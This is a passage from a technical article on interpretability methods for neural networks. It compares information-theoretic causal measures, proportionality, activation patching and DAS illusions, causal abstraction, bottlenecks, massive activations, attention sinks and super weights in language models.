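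They applied their measures to the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a climate cycle in the Pacific, and found that its two phases affect temperatures in the Pacific Northwest asymmetrically. An average over the phases would not have shown this. Estimating the effects of each state separately requires more data, because rare states provide few observations.

### Shared and joint influence

Scoring components separately also hides information that they share and information that exists only in combination. Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components*, introduced a method called SURD, which divides the entropy of a future outcome into four parts:

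- The redundant part is information that several variables each provide.
- The unique part is information that one variable provides and no other single variable does.
- The synergistic part is information that variables provide only together.
- The leak is the remaining uncertainty, which they attribute to unobserved variables.

Synergy is clearest in an exclusive-or. Suppose two neurons are independently on half the time, and the model answers "Mary" if and only if exactly one is on. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the answer, but together they carry 1 bit. Information flow from either neuron is also zero if the other is free to vary, and 1 bit if the other is held fixed. In activation patching, however, flipping either neuron changes the answer on every prompt. An information measure averaged over prompts can therefore be zero even when a single patched run shows an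 effect.

Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues tested SURD in 17 scenarios, including predator–prey models and turbulent flow. Its results fitted the known relationships in all 17. The best of four other methods did so in 14, in some cases with qualifications. None of the scenarios was a neural network.

SURD uses observational data, partly because interventions in physical systems can take a lot of resources and may push a system out of its natural state. But observation can't establish that the redundant part is causal. In the example where later layers read only neuron B, SURD would attribute the whole bit to A and B as redundant causality, although A has no effect. *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* makes the general point that joint mutual information is not itself a causal measure. Interventions are easy to run in a neural network, so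 there is less reason to rely on observation alone.

### Effective information

Effective information uses extreme interventions. *An information integration theory of consciousness* defines it as the mutual information between two parts of a system when independent random noise replaces the output of the first. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, applied it to neural networks by setting every neuron in a layer to a random value in its range and measuring how much information about these values reached the next layer.

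For a single connection into a neuron with a sigmoid activation function, effective information is greatest at a weight of about 2.72 (the constant e), so the largest weights don't transmit the most information. With a smaller weight, the receiving neuron barely responds, and with a much larger one it saturates, so most changes in the sending neuron don't affect it.

For a whole layer, Marrow and colleagues split effective information into two terms:

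effective information = sensitivity − degeneracy

Sensitivity adds up the information that each connection would transmit by itself. Degeneracy is the amount of that information lost because connections overlap. Another measure starts with the effective information of the layer and subtracts the total information transmitted between individual pairs of neurons while the whole layer receives noise. A positive result is interpreted as mostly informative joint effects, and a negative one as mostly noisy joint effects.

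The exclusive-or gives +1 bit because the pairs carry no information and the whole carries 1 bit. The result can be negative even without noise. If two neurons both copy the same on/off neuron, the sum counts the same bit twice, and the result is −1 bit.

Marrow and colleagues trained small networks to classify iris flowers and handwritten digits, running each task three times. Effective information changed most while the networks were learning fastest and was generally flat once they began to overfit. Layers came to differ from one another in sensitivity and degeneracy more in the digit networks than in the iris networks, though layers that the digit task didn't need barely changed. The digit networks also developed more positive joint effects. Marrow and colleagues hypothesize that this differentiation helps networks generalize, but results from two small tasks are weak evidence for that.

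Effective information uses random noise, so it doesn't depend on any dataset. Its proponents see this as an advantage, but it is a disadvantage for explaining what a layer does on real prompts, where most random combinations of activity never occur. The score measures what a layer could transmit, which may be very different from what it normally transmits.

### Bins, samples and other choices

The main practical obstacle is the number of possible states. A layer of six neurons has 262,144 joint states if each neuron's activity is sorted into eight bins. An attention head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers, and sorting each into just "high" and "low" gives about 18 quintillion joint states. No experiment can sample more than a tiny fraction of these, and entropy estimates from so few samples can be badly wrong.

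Marrow and colleagues had to shrink the digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and drop half of the digits. Even then, they used 10 million samples of noise, and they warn that wider layers may need many more. The number of terms in a full decomposition into unique, redundant and synergistic parts grows even faster, from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 7,579 with five.

Using fewer bins makes the calculation easier but can hide a neuron's influence. Suppose the activity of two neurons is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first makes the model answer "Mary" when it is above 0.5 and "John" otherwise. The second makes it answer "Mary" in the first and third quarters of the range and "John" in the other two. With two equal bins, the calculation gives 1 bit for the first neuron and 0 for the second. With four, it gives 1 bit for both. Using too many bins causes the opposite error.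 If every bin contains only one sample, even a neuron with random activity seems to predict the answer perfectly.

Marrow and colleagues found that the number of bins changed the size of effective information but not the shape of its curve, so results can still be compared if they use the same bins. Other methods replace the bins with different assumptions. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) treats a network's output as normally distributed around its prediction and assumes that every input lies between −L and L. If the network is linear and the noise is small, doubling L adds about 1 bit for every independent input, even though the network hasn't changed.

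The output side is easier for language models because they calculate a probability for every possible next word, so no bins are needed. A researcher could copy in an attention head's activity from a hundred donor prompts, one at a time, and calculate exactly how much information the choice of donor gives about the next word on a given prompt. With a hundred donors, the result can't exceed about 6.6 bits, and it depends on which prompts the researcher picks.

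## Proportionality and the size of the component

The more of a network a researcher treats as one component, the more information that component can carry about the output. If a layer takes the states it has on ordinary prompts, it carries at least as much information about the output as any single direction inside it, even when the rest of the layer is irrelevant to the task. Mutual causal information therefore can't show that a component is too big. Proportionality is supposed to show this, because it requires the description of a cause to include all the detail that matters to the effect and no more.

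### Scarlet or red

The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at red things and ignore other colors. It sees a scarlet card and pecks. The scarlet color caused the peck, but most people think red is the better explanation, because any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

Woodward turned this intuition into a condition with two parts:

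- The description of the cause gives accurate information about when the effect would have been different.
- It draws no distinctions between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect.

Describing the card as "scarlet or not scarlet" violates the first part, because it implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson card. Listing every shade separately violates the second part. "Red or not red" satisfies both.

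Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, measure how well a cause X meets this condition for an effect Y:

PROP = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y, X̂)

The numerator is the mutual causal information, and the denominator is the joint entropy, which is the total uncertainty about cause and effect together. PROP equals one minus the normalized form of Bourrat's variation of causal information. It falls below 1 if knowing the cause leaves the effect uncertain, which corresponds to the first part of the condition, or if knowing the effect leaves the cause uncertain, which corresponds to the second.

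They compare it with the specificity of the cause:

SPEC = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y)

This is the share of the uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes. Irrelevant detail in the cause doesn't lower it.

Suppose a neuron has four equally common activation levels. The model answers "Mary" at levels 1 and 2 and "John" at levels 3 and 4. The level fully determines the answer. It has an entropy of 2 bits, and the answer has an entropy of 1 bit.

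| Description of the neuron | Counterpart for the pigeon | SPEC | PROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four levels | Exact shade | 1 | 0.5 |
| Levels 1–2 or levels 3–4 | Red or not red | 1 | 1 |
| Level 1 or levels 2–4 | Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The last row shows that a coarser description isn't automatically more proportional, since grouping the wrong levels loses information about the answer. The best grouping also depends on the effect. If the model gave a different name at each of the four levels, PROP would be 1 for the full list of levels and 0.5 for the two groups. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that we can tell which description is more proportional only from the facts of the particular case.

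### Too fine or too coarse

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality doesn't even explain why red is better than scarlet. A variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan, meets both parts of Woodward's condition and has a PROP of 1, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan. A similar variable can be constructed for any effect by pairing the exact state that preceded it with an equally exact state that would have prevented it.

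Activation patching with a single donor run compares only two values of a component, its exact values in the clean run and the donor run. If swapping them flips the answer, the values and answers match perfectly. They would match just as well for a whole layer as for one direction in it, so a successful patch is no evidence that the component is the right size.

One repair is to require the values of the cause to cover every way the effect could have come about, which Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity. This favors red over the scarlet-or-cyan variable, but it also favors even broader variables over red. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with a current. A variable with the values "red card, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more cases than red does and still matches the outcomes one to one. By the same reasoning,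 an ecologist explaining a fall in the rabbit population should cite "foxes, hunters, influenza, a flood or an earthquake" instead of the rise in foxes. Ecologists don't do this, because it reveals almost nothing about what happened.

Requiring stability does not reliably favor red over the long list. Each route to pecking needs its own background conditions, such as enough light to see the card, so the list can fail in more ways than red can. But someone could write those conditions into the variable, as in "a red card in good light, or food with enough air moving to carry the smell, or…". That variable amounts to "a situation in which the pigeon would peck", yet it is proportional, exhaustive and as stable as a law of physics.

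Franklin-Hall concludes that something else must limit which variables are eligible. One option is to admit only properties that are natural in some metaphysical sense. Another, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can manipulate. Campbell's option would rule out very little in a neural network, where a researcher can set any activation.

Blanchard (2020) replies in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* that exhaustivity should cover only alternatives that exclude one another. Changing a card to cyan is one way of making it not red, so the explanation that cites red contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan explanation and more. Tickling doesn't exclude a red card, because someone can tickle a pigeon whatever the color of the card. The long list implies that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked without a red card, food, tickling or stimulation,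 but it leaves open whether changing the card alone would have prevented the pecking. Neither the long list nor the explanation that cites red contains the other, so proportionality doesn't rank them.

To rank them, Blanchard adds a principle he calls Specificity, which is not the same as causal specificity. Under this principle, an explanation is worse if it suggests interventions that would have changed nothing. The long list includes tickling as a possible cause, but nobody tickled this pigeon, so preventing tickling wouldn't have stopped the peck.

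This is a good answer for single events, and Blanchard limits it to them. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of all the causes is appropriate. An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, so his principle applies to it. A circuit is supposed to explain a behavior across many prompts, so it may be reasonable to group several of its heads under one description, such as "heads that copy the name they attend to".

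### What a coarser cause can add

Philosophers debate the pigeon example partly because they disagree about mental causation. Many defenders of mental causation say that a mental state can be a better cause of behavior than the brain state that realizes it, because the mental state is more proportional. Gebharter and Eronen find that proportionality doesn't settle whether high-level causes have any causal power of their own. In their model, the low-level state fixes the high-level state, and all influence runs through the low level. The high-level state can never have a higher SPEC than the low-level one, although it can have a higher PROP.

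One of Gebharter and Eronen's examples can be recast as a neuron with four equally common levels, at which the model answers "Mary" with probabilities of 50%, 80%, 20% and 20%. Grouping the first two levels and the last two raises PROP from 0.069 to 0.085 but lowers SPEC from 0.195 to 0.158. The grouped version is more proportional but offers less control, because it no longer separates the 50% level from the 80% level. Gebharter and Eronen also object that PROP is symmetric. It counts how much can be inferred about the cause from the effect, whereas control runs only from cause to effect.

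A coarser cause is therefore at best as good as a finer one, when the extra detail makes no difference to the effect. Woodward has moved towards this view. He dropped the second part of his condition after Shapiro and Sober pointed out an odd consequence. If X = 3 and X = 22 both lead to Y = 6, then under the old condition "because X was 3" is a worse explanation of Y than "because X was 3 or 22". Under the revised condition, naming the exact shade of the card is no worse than calling it red.

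Neither measure is enough by itself to choose a component. SPEC does not penalize a component for being too big, and PROP can favor a summary that leaves out something relevant. A sensible procedure is to check how much specificity a smaller component loses, then choose the smaller component if the loss is negligible.

### Layers, neurons and shared directions

In a network, a larger component is a more detailed variable than a smaller one. Many different states of a layer have the same value along a given direction, so that value summarizes the layer's state, just as "red" covers many shades.

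Suppose a layer contains ten independent directions, each on half the time, and one of them alone determines the answer. Patching the layer has the same effect as patching that direction, and SPEC is 1 for both. PROP is 1 for the direction and 0.1 for the layer. The layer's SPEC score shows only that it contains something relevant.

Components can also be too small. If 100 neurons each add 0.02 to the logit difference through a shared direction, removing one of them lowers the difference by only 0.02, which could easily go unnoticed, while removing the direction lowers it by 2.

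In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) found something similar in a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each MLP consists of units that explicitly compute fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. Each unit combines two values as "A and B", which is A × B, or as "A and not B", which is A × (1 − B). One pair of operations in the first layer separates very common tokens, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo".

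Removing this unit's output, or flipping its B value, changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Oskin then removed from the layer's whole output the direction that separates the two kinds of token, which takes the distinction away from every unit that carries it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a unit that tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

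These ratios may exaggerate how special the directions are. Activity in a network usually varies far more along some directions than others, and a random direction probably captures little of that variation. A direction with similar variance and no known meaning would be a fairer comparison. But the main result, that a search through single units would have discarded both units, doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

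Groups of units showed the same pattern. Removing the logic units from the first layer raised the loss by 2.23 nats, while removing them from any one later layer raised it only a little. The increases for single layers add up to about 3.5 nats, but removing the logic units from all the layers at once raised the loss by 5.16. Much of that increase isn't specific to logic units, because removing an equal number of random ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63.

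Learned features are meant to avoid the problem, because each one is a direction that a tool picks out to track a single thing. But the tool also determines how finely the features divide things. If it learned separate features for scarlet and crimson, each would score poorly as an explanation of the pecking, as in the last row of the first table. A researcher could test whether the division matters for a task by swapping one feature for the other. If the behavior stays the same, the two can be treated as one feature for that task, though they might have different effects on another.

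### A direction that works only when patched

If the relevant unit is often a direction, it makes sense to search for directions automatically. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, adjusts a direction v by gradient descent until patching along v alone changes the answers in the intended way. If a is the component's activity in the clean run and a′ its activity in the donor run, the patched activity is

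a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

where v has length one. The patch replaces the amount of activity along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how such a patch can mislead, starting with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × (first neuron) + 2 × (second neuron) + 1 × (third neuron) = x

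The first neuron copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the input to the output. Suppose the clean input is 1 and the donor input is 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
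| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch reproduces the donor's output perfectly, although patching both neurons in full has no effect. Activity along the halfway direction differs between the runs only because the first neuron differs. The patch spreads that difference over both neurons. This moves the second neuron from 0 to 2, a value it never has on any input, and activates a pathway that is normally dormant.

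This appears to contradict the result that a summary can't carry more information than the state it summarises only because the interventions differ. In Gebharter and Eronen's model, setting the summary leaves the underlying state in one of its usual configurations. Patching along a direction holds everything else fixed, so it can produce a combination like (3, 2, 1) that no input would.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John prompts. The layer-8 MLP sits between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little. DAS still found a direction among its hidden neurons that seemed to carry the S-Inhibition heads' signal about the position of the repeated name. The table compares this direction with one that DAS found in the residual stream after the same layer, using donor prompts with the two names in the opposite order.

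| What the researcher patches | Fall in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

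The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on anything later. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on that ignored part, as in the toy network. The residual-stream direction loses little of its effect when the ignored part is left out. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the names is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition heads also write to the residual-stream direction.

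The same paper argues that most MLPs between two communicating components will contain a misleading direction of this kind. It reports equivalent directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, and shows that a ROME edit is close to an intervention along a single direction in layers 20 to 35. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that the success of an edit was so weakly related to the tracing results.

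### Is it an illusion?

The MLP might instead contain two directions that both carry the signal and cancel each other. The toy network fits this description too, since patching along the sum of the first two neurons adds 4 to the output and patching along their difference subtracts 4. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* accepts this possibility, but calls the patch an illusion because strong features that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common.

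Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are simply facts about how the network represents information. They also argue that good directions can fail the test for illusions. In the toy network, the output depends only on activity along (0, 2, 1). The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Patching with the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third neuron would be classed as illusory.

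This calculation uses the part at its own length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length one, as the original test does, restores the full output of 5, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the third neuron look even worse. Rescaling also restores the full output for the halfway direction, because the output depends on only one direction and both rescaled parts lie along it. So the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative for a real MLP, whose output depends on 768 dimensions.

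They also object to the experiments. A fall in the logit difference can look large without changing any answers. If the probability of "Mary" drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, and "John" has the remaining probability each time, the logit difference halves. They regard the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find anything. That seems too strict, because several components usually contribute to a signal, and three that each halved the logit difference would together flip the answer. Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and may have learned only to return the donor's answer. The experiment with names avoided this problem by testing the direction on new names and sentence templates.

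The two sides largely agree about what the patches do. The −8% figure is the most useful for deciding what the MLP does in a normal run, because real prompts produce the MLP's whole donor activity, and copying it in doesn't move the answer towards the donor's. Researchers can check any direction they find in the same way, by patching the whole component that contains it. If the direction has a large effect and the component has none, they need further evidence, such as an earlier component that writes to the direction in normal use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also recommends searching in the residual stream, where earlier layers cannot bypass the patch at that token position.

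### Causal abstraction

DAS comes out of a theory called causal abstraction, which defines when a simple model correctly summarises a complicated one. For the Mary-and-John task, the simple model could have one intermediate variable, P, which records whether the repeated name came first. If it did, the answer is the second name, and otherwise the answer is the first. A researcher aligns P with part of the network and then runs two interventions for each pair of prompts:

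1. In the network, patch the aligned part from the donor run into the clean run and record the answer.
2. In the simple model, run the clean prompt with P set to its value on the donor prompt and record the answer.

If the answers always agree, the simple model is a correct abstraction of the network under these interventions. The share of pairs on which they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *MIB* used this kind of test to separate an option's position from its letter.

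This tests what each state does, which PROP and other measures built from bits can't test. Swapping the two names in the four-level example would leave PROP unchanged but make every prediction wrong.

Wu and colleagues used the measure to compare components of different sizes. A single direction gave an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention block and 4% in its MLP. No single attention head in the layer scored above 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most, but together they stayed below 20%, and accuracy reached its full level only when all the heads were included. A head can contribute to the signal without flipping any answers, though, and it would then score 0% on this measure. Wang and colleagues had identified 8.6 and 8.10 as S-Inhibition heads using the logit difference, which also captures partial effects.

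An abstraction can succeed without being unique or interesting. The toy network can be described as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, so the third neuron and the halfway direction both pass. A model that just returns the donor's answer fits any network in which some patch produces that answer. If the mapping from activations to variables can be complicated enough, almost any algorithm will fit.

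### The causal information bottleneck

Causal abstraction requires a researcher to propose the variables. The causal information bottleneck, which Simoes and colleagues developed from their causal information gain, constructs one instead. It compresses a component's state X into a summary T by minimising

I(X; T) − β × (causal information gain about Y from setting T)

The first term penalises detail, the second rewards control over the output, and β determines how much detail a bit of control is worth. For the neuron with four levels, the options include:

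| Summary | Detail (bits) | Control (bits) | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four levels | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| Levels 1–2 or levels 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Level 1 or levels 2–4 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 − 0.31β |
| No distinctions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If β is above 1, the best summary is the one with two equal groups, which also has the highest PROP. If β is below 1, the best summary discards everything. Unlike PROP, the method makes the trade-off explicit. For the neuron with probabilities of 50%, 80%, 20% and 20%, a high enough β would keep the first two levels separate and merge the last two, which have the same effect.

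The ordinary information bottleneck, an older method, keeps whatever helps to predict the output, which would include a neuron that always matches the answer but has no effect on it. The causal version gives such a neuron no credit.

But the causal version doesn't penalise a variable for being too close to the output. Suppose a researcher applies it to the residual stream after the last layer, on prompts where the answer is always "Mary" or "John". The ideal summary records only which name the model is about to output, just as "a situation in which the pigeon would peck" describes a situation only by the pigeon's response.

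## Bottlenecks, enabling conditions and functional components

A bottleneck, such as the residual stream after the last layer, gets a high score from patching and from information measures even if it only passes along information computed elsewhere.

### Why a bottleneck must score high

Suppose every path from the prompt to the output runs through a component B. The output then depends on the prompt only through B's state, so

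f(x) = g(B(x))

where f is the network, B(x) is B's state on prompt x, and g is everything that comes after B. Patching in B's state from a donor prompt x′ gives

g(B(x′)) = f(x′)

which is exactly the donor run's output. B therefore accounts for 100% of the difference between the two runs, for every pair of prompts, every task and every readout. Nothing in this argument depends on what B does.

The residual stream at all token positions after any one layer is a bottleneck, because the next layer reads nothing else. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, patching the whole stream from one into the other in an 80-layer model gives the same perfect score after layer 2 as after layer 79, so the score can't show at what depth the model works out its answer.

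The stream at a single position is only a partial bottleneck, because later layers may get the same information from other positions. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* by replacing the stream at one position and layer of Llama 3.1 8B with an average. On a basic arithmetic question, every token mattered until about the middle of the network, and replacing any of them after that had very little effect. Earlier layers had presumably copied the needed information to other positions by then. The experiment shows when the model stops using a position, but a position can matter a great deal at a layer that doesn't change its contents.

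The same holds for scores in bits. Let A be anything upstream that affects the answer Y only through B. The information that A and B jointly provide about Y splits in two ways:

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A)

The term I(Y; A | B) is what A adds for someone who already knows B. It is zero, because A affects the answer only through B. The term I(Y; B | A) can't be negative, so

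I(Y; B) ≥ I(Y; A)

This is the data-processing inequality. It also applies to interventions, provided that B's states occur as often when the experimenter sets B as when the experimenter sets A.

Suppose the answer is one of four equally likely names. One head determines which pair of names the answer is in, another determines whether it is the first or second name of that pair, and B passes both results on. Each head carries 1 bit of information about the answer and B carries 2, so B ranks first even though it determines neither result.

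The simplest case is a component that only copies its input. Suppose head A selects a name, and component C copies A's output to the position where the network computes its logits. Patching C then has the same effect as patching A for every donor prompt, unless A also affects the logits by another route. The network needs C to produce the answer, but no patching score could show that A selected the name and C only copied it.

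Few components smaller than the whole residual stream are strict bottlenecks, but partial bottlenecks still get credit for whatever they relay, so the problem remains in real networks. A bottleneck can also compute something itself, as the matrix that turns the last vector into logits does.

### Components that must be present

Enabling conditions score near the top in any zero-ablation ranking because removing one severely damages performance, even though its state doesn't determine the answer.

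The clearest known cases are massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest (Sun, Chen et al., 2024, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*). In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is around 2,600 and the median is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the stream for a short sentence are massive. They always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

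They replaced these numbers in the layer where the numbers first appear and let the rest of the model run. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 5.47 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.47 equally likely tokens.

| Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal values | 5.47 | 68.95% |
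| Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Without its massive activations, the model does no better than guessing, which would give about 40% on these benchmarks. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero caused no drop. Zero ablation would therefore rank these four activations above almost everything else in the model. Mean ablation would rank them at the bottom, because their normal values vary little (2,557 on average for the largest, with a standard deviation of 141 over 100 texts) and the model's performance doesn't depend on that variation.

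The pattern doesn't hold in every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Replacing massive activations with their means was again almost always harmless. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 10.89 to 110 in Falcon-7B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would be badly affected. A massive activation is therefore not always an enabling condition, and finding out whether it is one requires removing it.

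Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out where massive activations come from and why their exact values matter so little:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention heads apply the same fixed transformation to it on every prompt. This pushes nearly any token towards one particular direction. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.
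2. One or two early MLPs strongly amplify that direction and write enormous values into a few dimensions.
3. The values stay in the residual stream, because most later layers add numbers hundreds or thousands of times smaller.
4. Before each layer reads the stream, normalisation divides the vector by its length. The few enormous values dominate the length, so everything else shrinks almost to nothing. Tokens that were quite different now give nearly the same vector.
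5. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers add equally large values of the opposite sign, which cancels them.

By step 4, later layers receive nearly a constant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call massive activations implicit parameters, because the network could have stored the same constant in its weights.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger for massive activations to a single input dimension of the amplifying MLP. They appear when that dimension's value rises above a threshold in some models, or falls below one in others. On this account, the dimension works like a switch, much like a permissive cause in developmental biology.

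Such a constant can span more than one or two tokens. LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by diffusion instead of one token at a time, has a dimension that stays up to five times as large as the next largest at every position. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing this dimension makes the model repeat itself endlessly on any prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the largest dimension lowers accuracy only slightly on a small set of maths problems. The paper compares LLaDA's dimension to a learned constant. Replacing the dimension with its mean would test this directly.

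### What attention sinks do

Massive activations affect attention in many models by producing attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever they mean. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the MLP output that creates the massive activations at the first token made the sinks disappear at every depth.

Sinks likely arise because attention weights have to sum to one. When no token is relevant, a head still has to put its attention somewhere harmless. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) notes that other researchers have described sinks as structural anchors.

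Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the first explanation by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. In some models, they multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number that can shrink the output towards zero. If sinks substitute for such a gate, models with gates should not develop sinks.

| Design | Perplexity | Share of attention sinks | Largest activation |
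|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate that depends on the current representation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate that never changes | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Different normalisation | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Training only on predictions with a long context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

A gate removes most attention sinks, but only if its value depends on the text. This is good evidence that the function of sinks is to adjust how much each head contributes as the text changes. They mostly seem to help heads focus on nearby words, which would explain why few sinks develop when the model never has to predict from a short context.

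This result is compatible with an earlier experiment that seems to point the other way. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head an extra key and value that never change, and models trained with them didn't need to develop massive activations, although Owen and colleagues found that this remedy fails in some other models. A constant key doesn't imply a constant amount of attention, because each query still determines how much attention goes to it. The constant key is an enabling condition, and the varying amount of attention is the functional component.

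The normalisation experiment shows that a model can have sinks without massive activations. It doesn't show that an existing model could keep working after losing its massive activations, because the retrained models had 100 billion tokens of training in which to learn another solution. Removing massive activations from a standard model, without that retraining, also removes its sinks.

### Super weights, supernodes and hub neurons

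Massive activations can depend on a single number in the weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one such number in Llama-7B and called it a super weight. It is in the third layer's MLP and amplifies an already large input into a massive activation. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights.

| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
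|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Remove the super weight but restore the massive activation | 50.1% | 721 |

Restoring the massive activation recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act by other routes.

A weight is the same on every prompt, so it has no range of normal states and can't explain why the model answers "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on the next. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that some factors above 1 improved accuracy very slightly. This tests the effect of graded changes to the weights, but the trained model never uses the changed values.

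"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" also proposes that the super weight suppresses very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its first choice is "the", at 9.0%. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight made "the" about twice as likely and a comma about ten times as likely. But a model that can no longer use the context may fall back on whatever is common in its training text. Other equally severe damage might raise the probability of "the" just as much, so comparing the two would be a better test of the proposal.

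*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, removing the largest weights instead had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't make a weight critical.

A further experiment tested whether important weights are also good ones to adjust. Fine-tuning only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B lowered its accuracy on school science questions from 61% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Fine-tuning 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix raised it to 64%. Most of the 100 are probably not super weights in the original sense, so the experiment is weaker evidence about super weights than the paper's title suggests. Still, adjusting a component that controls a model's behavior should give some useful control,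 and adjusting these weights only broke the model.

Whole neurons can be critical too. In *Supernodes and Halos*, Cherilyn and Safaai (2026) scored each MLP neuron by half the average of (activity × slope of the loss)², an estimate of how much the loss would rise without it. In the median layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of neurons accounted for 58.7% of the total score. Removing half of all the MLP neurons, including the top ones, raised perplexity from 6.2 to more than 800,000. Removing the same number but keeping the top ones did far less damage.

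These neurons vary with the kind of text. Cherilyn and Safaai made separate lists for encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and scientific papers. On average, only about 6% of the neurons on at least one of two lists were on both. A neuron that is a universal enabling condition should be on every list. If many of these neurons had domain-specific functions, the overlap would be small, but noise in the ranking would also reduce it. Comparing two lists from the same domain would show how much of the difference is due to noise.

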